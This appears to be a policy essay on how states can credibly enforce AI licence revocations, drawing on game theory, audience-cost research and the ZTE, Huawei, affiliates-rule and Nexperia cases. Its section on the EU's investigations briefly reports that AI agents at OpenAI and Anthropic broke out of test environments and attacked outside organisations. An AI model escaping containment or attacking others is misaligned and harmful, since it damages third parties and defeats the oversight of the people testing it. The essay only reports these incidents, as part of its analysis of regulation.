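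In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival there knows it will. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last rival, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, and all 20 rivals open shops. Yet fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest seems the obvious strategy. Selten accepted the logic against it but said he would fight the early rivals if he were running the chain, which is why he called it a paradox.

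Two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved it by assuming the rivals think there is a small chance that this chain always fights, perhaps because its owner enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, since a single concession would reveal that it is ordinary and every later rival would move in. The rivals foresee this and stay out until only a few towns are left.

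The running example fits Kreps and Wilson's version. Developers think the enforcer is probably an ordinary one that loses 2 by punishing, but may be a committed one that always revokes. An ordinary enforcer can still deter them if enough opportunities to violate lie ahead:

| Chance that the enforcer is committed | Opportunities needed, counting the present one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
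| 1 in 10 | 3 |
| Just over 1 in 3 | 1 |

The last row gives the one-in-three chance that deters a developer when reputation plays no part. The first row shows how little doubt is enough when many cases remain.

However, frontier AI has few developers, and serious violations may be rare. Suppose each licensed developer gets an opportunity for a worthwhile violation once every 24 years on average. With three licensees, a lax enforcer suffers a violation every eight years, which gives the *B* of 0.5 used above. With one licensee, *B* is only about 0.17. Even at δ = 0.9, the enforcer then loses 1.5 from a lax reputation, so it does not punish.

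The table also does not discount the value of preventing a violation in the distant future. If opportunities to violate come seven years apart and δ is 0.9, preventing the next violation is worth about 1.9 now, slightly less than the 2 the enforcer loses by punishing. Punishing would then be worthwhile only if the enforcer expected its reputation to prevent more than one violation.

There are so few cases that the first will shape developers' expectations more than any later one. An enforcer might want to start with a small developer, whose licence it can revoke without much disruption, but a large developer would learn little from this because it knows that its own removal would hurt the hospitals far more.

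### What a public promise adds

If reputation is worth only 1.2 to the enforcer, it needs a further 0.8 to make punishment worthwhile. A public promise could add that 0.8 if breaking it would harm the government enough. A stake of that size, like the fee for stopping a revocation, would still let the enforcer back down in an epidemic.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this tying hands and distinguishes it from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer an audience cost if they fail to act. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot get it back whatever they do later. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although doing so also makes war more likely.

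A determined enforcer loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never breaks its promise. Sunk costs, however, can mislead developers about which enforcers are determined. Suppose developers don't know whether the enforcer would lose 3 or 9 by revoking a license. An enforcer that would lose 3 revokes after a violation, so deterring the violation saves it 3. One that would lose 9 does nothing, so deterrence saves it the 4 it would lose from the violation. If looking tough required spending 3.5 on a new inspectorate, only the second enforcer, which is bluffing, would find it worthwhile.

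A second supplier avoids this problem because it also makes revocation cheaper. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds this kind of signal, the reducible cost, to Fearon's list. The signaller pays at the start and recovers some of the money if it follows through. Similarly, a country that has built bomb shelters loses fewer people if it goes to war. The paper also adds the instalment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, which the signaller keeps paying whether or not it follows through.

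### Whether voters punish a broken promise

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) tested audience costs with survey experiments in the United States. About 1,100 adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. The invader's government, motives and military strength varied at random, as did the American interests at stake. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he threatened to push the invaders back with American troops but then sent none.

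The neighbour got no help in either version, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Among respondents, 33% disapproved of how the president handled the situation when he stayed out from the start, compared with 49% when he made the threat and backed down. The gap widened when he went further before retreating, for instance by moving troops. Many of those who disapproved mentioned his inconsistency or the damage to the country's credibility.

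A prime minister who revokes the licence may lose 20 points over longer hospital queues, so the 16-point gap doesn't show that a leader would rather keep the promise. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) makes this kind of comparison by measuring presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. It also finds that what presidents say can affect the size of the audience cost.

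Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders avoid threats that would bind them, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. Voters also care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. The authoritarian governments that receive threats often don't think about the threatening state's voters.

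Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs appeared, the public had already wanted a hard line. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other on the Nile, the British public was already furious when Lord Salisbury's government published its uncompromising letters to Paris. Salisbury was also more flexible than his cabinet, so publishing the letters may not have been the deliberate attempt to commit himself that it resembles.

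Leaders who want to retreat also have plenty of excuses. They can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant, that some token gesture fulfilled the threat, or that circumstances have changed. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank sharply when the president pointed to new information. If a developer has since run the missing tests and found no danger, ministers could point to those results in the same way.

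Some scholars reply that large audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who fear them never make empty threats. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, therefore estimate each country's cost indirectly, from a model in which leaders anticipate it. Snyder and Borghard accept part of the objection but point out that leaders do sometimes back down, and researchers can see what happens to those who do. They also suspect surveys exaggerate the effect, because researchers tell survey respondents about a broken threat they might otherwise never have noticed.

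Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues that states generally refuse to tie their hands at all, because they want to be free to stay out of the wrong war, especially one that could become nuclear. An unnecessary revocation would do far less damage than an unnecessary war, so governments may be more willing to bind themselves in a licence. They accepted the snapback of sanctions on Iran and automatic rulings at the WTO. But Reiter's argument is a good reason to expect loopholes in whatever they sign.

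### Whether the other side notices

An audience cost deters a developer only if the developer knows about it. Snyder and Borghard doubt that foreign dictators know about these costs, but the evidence from the public is more encouraging. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026), 1,404 American adults read about a country that objected to a US base in a neighbouring state. The country either threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, or made no threat, depending on the version.

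Respondents from the threatened country guessed how citizens of the country making the threat would judge their leader. The share who expected those citizens to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. The difference did not vary significantly between democracies and dictatorships. Before learning how the crisis ended, respondents also thought an attack was more likely if there was a threat, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship.

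These were ordinary Americans, but the people who decide whether to skip a test are company executives. A large developer has lawyers and lobbyists in each of the five capitals, so it probably understands a minister's political position better than Khrushchev understood Kennedy's, and it will know if the voters don't care.

A state that breaks a commitment can also lose the trust of foreign observers. In an experiment published in 2025, Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Reading this lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant.

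The broken commitment had less consistent effects on respondents' trust in either country and their willingness to work with it. The experiment was about promises of peace, and people may react differently to a broken promise to punish. If the five enforcing states are allies, they may forgive one another easily. Harsher judgement would come from states that already distrust them, and those states may be glad to see a revocation fail.

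### Whether past firmness matters

The formula for *B* assumes that developers judge the enforcing states by what they did last time. Political scientists disagree about whether governments judge one another this way.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises among the European powers before the First World War. He drew on a psychological finding that people tend to attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversary is pleased and so assumes that the state had no choice, not that it is weak. The adversary is displeased if the state stands firm, and may well conclude that the state is resolute.

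In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press compared two explanations of how leaders judge threats in a crisis: by whether the other side kept its word before, or by its present power and interests. He examined German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British views of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Power and interests explained the judgements better. Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, but Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

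Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo objected in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that these studies start too late. A state with a strong reputation may never face a crisis, and once a crisis has begun, both sides have already taken reputation into account. They therefore used statistics on many countries to examine which ones were challenged in the first place. Countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones than countries that had stood firm.

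A hidden weakness could still explain this result if it made a country both back down and attract challengers. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied the decision whether to start a dispute, which most resembles a developer's decision whether to skip a test. The developer has little to go on except the current costs and the record.

Press's findings fit the later stage better. Once the five states have caught the developer, it will judge their resolve more by how badly their hospitals need its model today than by a firm decision they made five years ago. The states therefore cannot rely on their reputation in place of a second supplier. Mercer's theory suggests that developers would learn more from a revocation, which they dislike, than from leniency, which they can attribute to a hard winter or an election. If so, *B* is smaller than the states fear, and a single revocation may repair much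 of the damage from an earlier lapse.

### When one side expects to pull far ahead

Reputation and audience costs both depend on other people's opinions still mattering in the future. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what happens to both if a state expects AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way over its rivals indefinitely. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but rivals who believed in it might attack first. The paper therefore examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

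Patell and Guest doubt that a public promise would be enough, because the gains from breaking it could be far larger than an ordinary audience cost. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other governments can normally hold a state to its word because it will need to deal with them again, but a dominant state might no longer need them. Patell and Guest don't expect the audience cost to fall to zero, since the United States could also prosper as a respected leader, but they think it is probably too small to hold the country to its promise by itself.

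In their model, the promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Sunk costs work no better, for the same reason that the grand inspectorate fails. The state with the worst intentions has the most to gain by looking harmless, so it will accept any sunk cost that a harmless state would accept.

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about promises not to attack rather than threats to punish a developer, but its reasoning about the future applies to both. Suppose the enforcing states think there is a one-in-four chance each year that one company or country will pull so far ahead that the licensing regime no longer matters. A δ of 0.9 then falls to about 0.68, and the loss from a lax reputation falls from 4.5 to roughly 1, so the states no longer have enough reason to punish. A developer that expects to be far ahead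 within a year may also stop worrying about its next licence.

The same expectation could strengthen the case for punishing this violation. If the untested model might give its developer or home state a decisive lead, *v* could be much higher than 4, and the five would have to act for that reason, regardless of any concern for their reputation.

Patell and Guest also warn that a state's intentions can change, because new people take office and holding power changes people. They suggest regular diplomacy to renew assurances, and more oversight by Congress so that a president who broke the promise would face objections. In the five states, each new government should therefore repeat the promise when it takes office. The states should also raise any deposits as the AI industry grows, since a sum that looks large today could soon be trivial.

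### What to promise

A minister who promises only "serious consequences" can send a stern letter and claim to have kept the promise. The promise should name the violation, the penalty and the date by which the penalty will take effect. A prime minister might say, "If the review board finds that a developer deliberately hid a model from the testers, my government will stop using all its models within 30 days."

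The promise has to be worded to close the obvious loopholes. Patell and Guest cite an American bill that would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. It defined this as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so the definition would not cover it. A minister could likewise "pause" a licence penalty without cancelling it. The promise should therefore state that a pause counts as breaking it, and that tests run after the violation do not cancel the penalty.

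The enforcing states should promise only a penalty they expect to impose, because breaking one promise makes the next harder to believe.

Voters care mainly about substance, so ministers should also explain the rule before anyone breaks it. Few people will be angry that a government missed a deadline in an international agreement, but more may be angry that it let a company put an untested model in their hospital after saying it wouldn't.

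### Who should make the promise

The head of government has the most to lose by breaking a promise to impose the penalty, but the health minister will probably have to defend the penalty in public, so both should make the promise. If only the technology minister makes it, colleagues can later say they never agreed.

The main opposition party should also endorse the penalty. Snyder and Borghard report Kenneth Schultz's finding that democratic leaders rarely make irrevocable threats unless the opposition agrees with the policy. A developer that sees both parties committed has less reason to wait for an election. Opposition leaders who have endorsed the penalty also find it harder to campaign against the hospital queues that the penalty causes.

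Party loyalty may do little to protect a leader from audience costs. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump. However, the experiment dealt with foreign threats, and supporters may be more forgiving when keeping the promise would disrupt services they use.

Each of the five governments should make the promise in its own name. If they issue only a joint statement, each can blame the others when nothing happens. In the earlier example, a state gained 2.2 by staying out of a joint cut-off, so its audience cost and loss of reputation must together exceed 2.2 to deter it. These losses can be that large only if people know which state stayed out.

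### How to make backing down visible

People in the survey experiments learned about the broken promise because the researchers told them. Real voters may hear nothing, particularly if a ministry quietly renews a contract. The five states can make broken promises easier to notice with a public register that lists each government's promise, the minister responsible and the deadline. The review board should maintain the register, since ministers would be tempted to edit it.

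When the board issues a notice of violation, the register should start a separate entry for each state. By the deadline, each government would have to enter that it has applied the penalty, applied it with the listed exemptions, or not applied it. If a government enters nothing, the register should show "not applied". The minister should then have to take questions in parliament within a week, whichever answer the government gave.

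Keeping exemptions secret would defeat the purpose of putting the enforcing states' reputation at stake. American law lets a president limit reports on some covert operations to eight members of Congress, and Patell and Guest note that exceptions of this kind can leave the other members uninformed indefinitely. An enforcing state may have good reason to hide how its intelligence service uses the violator's model. It could give the details to the review board in private, but the register should still show that an exemption exists, how large it is and when it ends.

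## Carrying out the penalty and keeping it in place

A government can still end the penalty early after recording it as "applied" on the first day. Over the next few months, its hospitals will complain, the developer will offer to settle, and the developer's home state may retaliate. Each time, ministers will have to decide whether to continue the penalty.

Under the draft clause, a violation serious enough for revocation would lead to these steps:

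| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors send their evidence to the review board and suspend the developer's new business |
| 30 | The board publishes its notice, with the date when users will lose the model and the terms for getting the licence back |
| 60 | Revocation takes effect, except for named essential services |
| 120 | The last permits for those services expire |

The suspension on day 0 is an addition to the clause. Without it, the developer could spend a month signing up customers who would later plead for an exemption.

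### What tempts ministers to stop

A suspension of new business does the five states little harm in its first month, so ministers may be content to leave it at that and call it firm action while they put off revocation. The board should therefore have to decide by day 30, whatever the developer has offered in the meantime. Existing users may need security repairs, so the suspension should allow those repairs but otherwise stay in place. If the model itself is dangerous, the inspectors should switch it off on day 0.

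Officials should publish the notice promptly, though they may also worry about alarming patients. Hospitals that don't know the date won't start switching, and on day 60 their ministers will have an honest reason to postpone. A delay of a few days makes sense if the notice would reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. The notice should list the services that qualify for a permit and the replacement users can switch to. Anthropic's customers had no such help in June 2026, when they lost two models overnight.

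Permits for essential services are justified where a sudden switch would endanger lives, but ministers will be tempted to renew them. In May 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, and gave customers a 90-day permit to keep existing networks and phones running. It extended the permit five times, partly to help rural American phone companies, and didn't let it expire until August 2020. Users who have seen one extension have less reason to prepare for the next deadline. A hospital that asks for more time should therefore have to show the results of a trial run on its replacement.

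After day 60, the main pressure to stop is likely to come from the home state. With a second supplier ready, the five states expected to lose 3.5 by revoking the licence. Losing the model and the data-centre rent accounted for 1.5 of this, and those losses end within a few months. The other 2 was an allowance for retaliation that might not happen. If the home state withdraws all the trade and cooperation at risk, the five lose 6 to retaliation instead of 2.

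The home state can offer to restore both if the five give in. They cannot recover the 1.5 they have spent on switching, but they could recover 6, which is more than the 4 they would lose by letting the violation stand. They may then want to stop a revocation they were right to start. Retaliation that the home state can reverse puts more pressure on them than permanent harm would, because giving in cannot undo a permanent loss. The fee of 3 for stopping a revocation would be enough in this example, because they would then lose 7 by giving in and recover only 6.

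An epidemic, or new evidence that the board made a mistake, can justify pausing the penalty at this stage. Any pause should have an end date, and the developer's deposit should stay forfeited.

Outsiders should be able to check whether the developer has met the terms for reinstatement. The developer might have to run the missing tests, remove the managers who hid the model, pay a new deposit and admit inspectors. Officials may prefer vague terms because they hope to demand more later, but a developer that cannot tell what would end the revocation has little reason to start complying, and ministers can soften vague terms in private. The states can restore access in stages as the developer meets the terms, which rewards progress without ending the whole penalty.

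### ZTE and the ban that lasted 89 days

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, admitted to 380 violations of American export rules, including illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. It paid $892 million. Another $300 million fine and a seven-year ban on receiving American goods and technology would stay suspended as long as ZTE kept to the settlement.

In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, asked what had happened to employees whom ZTE had promised to discipline. ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid bonuses to all but one of the employees. The bureau gave notice on 13 March that it might activate the ban, and ZTE confirmed three days later that it had made false statements. The ban began on 15 April. According to the Federal Register's *Order Activating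 Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), the bureau chose the ban over simply collecting the $300 million because paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, and paying another third of that sum was unlikely to reform it.

In April, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described the ban on ZTE as a regulatory action unrelated to any trade measures. The ban was supposed to last until 13 March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). But ZTE could not operate without American parts, and on 10 May it said it had suspended its major operations. Three days later, President Trump tweeted that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business, giving the reason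 as "too many jobs in China lost" (Fortune, 2018).

On 22 May, in remarks the White House published, Trump told reporters that he was reviewing the ban as a favour to Xi, who had asked him to look into it. He said that the ban hurt ZTE's American suppliers and that he was considering a very large fine and new management instead. He added that when he thought about trade with China, he was also thinking about its help with North Korea. Iklé had predicted that an injured state would hold back because of other business like this.

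The Bureau of Industry and Security approved a new settlement with ZTE on 8 June. Under its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), ZTE could end the ban by paying $1 billion within 60 days and placing another $400 million in escrow, an account held by a bank, within 90 days. ZTE met both conditions early, and the bureau lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days.

A permit to support existing users came only after the ban had lasted 78 days. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) describes the permit, which ran from 2 July to 1 August and covered maintenance of existing networks, support for ZTE phones and warnings about security weaknesses. An earlier permit for the same purposes could have protected phone users without helping ZTE to make new products.

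The United States still penalized ZTE under the settlement. The company replaced its entire board and senior leadership and accepted monitors chosen by the Commerce Department for ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018). The settlement also included a new ban, suspended for ten years. Android Central's *U.S. government signs an agreement with ZTE to lift export ban* (2018) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the affair cost the company more than $3 billion. The bureau put ZTE's Iranian business at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company lost more money than it gained by breaking the rules.

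The bureau had decided in April that more fines were unlikely to reform ZTE, but in May, less than six weeks into the ban, the president chose a fine and new management. A company with a powerful home state could conclude that it would face a large fine but probably avoid being shut out for years, while one whose government had nothing to offer Washington might expect worse.

The favour to Xi brought the United States no clear return. China's competition authorities restarted their stalled review of a bid by Qualcomm, an American chip company, to buy NXP, but Fortune (2018) reported that it was unclear whether this was connected with ZTE. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in July because China had still not approved it.

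Some members of Congress wanted to reinstate the ban, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018). In June, the Senate passed a defence bill that would have done so, but the final law only stopped federal agencies from buying or using certain ZTE equipment. Once the president had settled, opponents needed a new law to undo his decision. They would have had a stronger position if the original settlement had required Congress to approve an early end to the ban.

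### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. A listed company could avoid this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule, usually called the affiliates rule, that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The draft licence clause similarly bans a violator's models no matter who sells them.

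Nine days later China announced wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and weapons. It had introduced narrower controls in April. China supplies most of the world's rare earths, and other countries would need years to replace that supply.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said in an interview, quoted by the sanctions-data company Kharon, that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year "in return for" a suspension of China's rare-earth licensing. The US suspension began on 10 November, 41 days after the bureau published the rule. Some exceptions were due to last up to 60 days (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so parts of the rule may never have taken full effect.

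The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) included a kind of snapback, under which the restrictions would return on 10 November 2026 and stay in force indefinitely unless the bureau extended the suspension. The bureau extended it until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which gives no reason. China extended its own suspension to the same date while the two governments negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

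The bureau could stop this snapback by itself, without a vote, a fee or any advance notice to the public, so the default had little effect. It did force the bureau to publish a decision, which let outsiders see that the suspension had continued.

Whether the United States gave up depends on what it wanted from the rule. In the agreement between governments, it recovered access to rare earths. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China also promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and to end its retaliation against American chip companies. But the companies affected by the rule paid no fine, accepted no monitors and changed nothing about their conduct, so as a penalty it achieved much less than the ban on ZTE.

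The case is only partly comparable to a revocation, because the rule covered companies based on who owned them, whether or not they had broken any rule. The restrictions on companies named on the Entity List also stayed in force. The bureau estimated that exporters would submit only 245 fewer licence applications during the one-year suspension, but this excludes sales they would have abandoned without applying had the rule stayed in force.

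A future violator could infer that its home state can win relief by withholding something hard to replace. If the five states rely on the home state for chips or rare earths, they need other sources of those as well as a second supplier of AI models. Otherwise the home state can get the revocation lifted even if every hospital has switched smoothly.

### Nexperia and the minister's order

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, which carmakers use in very large numbers. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States had put on its Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule covered Nexperia too.

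On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. His ministry feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. In early October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and took control of the company away from Wingtech.

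China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting finished chips. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. By the end of the month Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and European carmakers were warning that theirs might stop too. Carmakers need months to approve a substitute chip, so a missing part that costs a few cents can delay a whole car.

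Under the agreement between Trump and Xi, China would also let Nexperia's facilities in China ship chips again, the South China Morning Post's *Trump-Xi deal* reported. China's commerce ministry confirmed exemptions for some exports on 1 November and said on 9 November that it had taken steps to authorise exports for civilian use, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days, and called this a show of goodwill.

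The court did not follow him. Wingtech acknowledged in its half-year report for 2026 that the ruling was still in force and still limited its control, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in those six months, compared with a profit of 474 million a year earlier.

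On 11 November 2026 the court went further and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Most of the orders carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's filing. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) also reports that a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August.

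The minister got shipments resumed and gave up his order, but he reached no settlement with Wingtech. The Dutch side kept control of Nexperia's European operations only because a court had acted separately. This somewhat supports giving the decision to an independent board. The judges did not have to answer for idle car factories, and Nexperia's European managers had asked them to intervene, so one party always wanted the case to continue.

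Their persistence had a drawback. The court-appointed officials who now oversee Nexperia say that Wingtech has in effect separated the Chinese subsidiaries from the rest of the company. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply, and the Chinese business has found other sources for the wafers that Europe stopped sending. A revocation could likewise leave a developer with a separate business in its home state, where the enforcing states would have no inspectors.

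Nobody had established that Nexperia broke a common rule, and the minister described his order as a precaution. A licensed developer could still learn from the case that cutting off the supply of an essential part may make a minister back down within weeks, but that a court will probably take longer to do so, if it does at all.

### The European Union's investigations

The European Union may soon face a similar decision about American AI companies. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

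The Commission decides alone, so EU governments cannot wait for one another to restrict a model. It can begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers to reduce a risk. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make the promises binding and close the matter, but Article 93 sets no deadline for the dialogue.

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both developers requests for information in October. As of 6 December, it was still assessing their replies and had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

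No authority has found that either company broke the AI Act. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, October 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Europeans use these companies' products heavily. By OpenAI's count, about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Many of them could switch to another chatbot in minutes, but a company that has built its customer service on one of the models would need much longer, so the count doesn't measure how much harm a restriction would do. Many businesses also reach the models through cloud services and office software from Microsoft, Amazon and others, so they may not appear in either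 developer's list of European customers.

The main European alternative is Mistral, a French developer. Europeans could also run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. They could use Google's models too, but these come from the same home state.

The United States has threatened to retaliate over European digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he said discriminated against American technology companies. That December the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among its possible targets. These threats concerned digital taxes, fines and rules for online platforms, and came before the inquiries into the AI agents. They still matter for estimating *m*, because limits on chip exports would make it harder for Mistral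 to take on customers who had lost another model.

Since December 2023, EU law has allowed the bloc to respond to economic coercion with its own tariffs and restrictions, but a qualified majority of member governments must first agree that coercion is taking place. An exporter in one country and a hospital in another may want different answers, so the free-riding problem could return here even though the Commission alone decides whether to restrict a model.

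### Signs that follow-through is failing

Governments rarely announce that they have given up on a penalty. Outsiders can look for signs of this in a government's published decisions, but each sign may also have an innocent explanation.

Extending a deadline is less worrying if fewer people are using the violator's product each time. The Pentagon, for example, extended its deadline for removing Claude but kept moving work to other models. The United States extended Huawei's permit five times but tightened its other restrictions on the company in the meantime. The extended suspension of the affiliates rule is a worse sign because the bureau gave no reason and set no condition for ending it. With each extension, the enforcer should therefore state how much of the developer's business has stopped and what remains.

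**Widening exemptions.** Officials can track what share of the developer's former sales the exemptions cover. In the running example, the developer loses 12 from full revocation and saves 4 by breaking the rule. If exemptions cover two thirds of its business, it loses only 4, so even certain revocation no longer deters it. If it expects only a 50% chance of revocation, exemptions covering one third are enough to remove the deterrent. These figures assume that every sale is equally profitable, so exempting a few large customers could matter more than one would expect from their number.

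**A violation that becomes a dispute.** Calling a violation a dispute implies that both sides must compromise, when it is the developer who has to put the violation right. *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China's commerce ministry said it and the Dutch government had agreed to help the companies settle the Nexperia "dispute" through consultation. That was the Chinese ministry's account, and the Dutch had never formally found the company in violation. But if ministers start to speak of a disagreement or a misunderstanding after a licensing board has formally found a violation, they are probably preparing to drop the penalty. Readers can check whether official statements still name the violation and what the developer must do about it.

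A developer has more reason to settle quickly if the penalty stays in force during talks. ZTE, for example, negotiated while it was unable to buy American parts. If the enforcing states suspend the penalty before talks begin, the developer can keep selling and has reason to prolong the talks. The talks with Iran dragged on in this way until the power to restore UN sanctions (the "snapback") was about to expire. A government that is serious about talks will publish the date on which the penalty takes effect if the talks fail.
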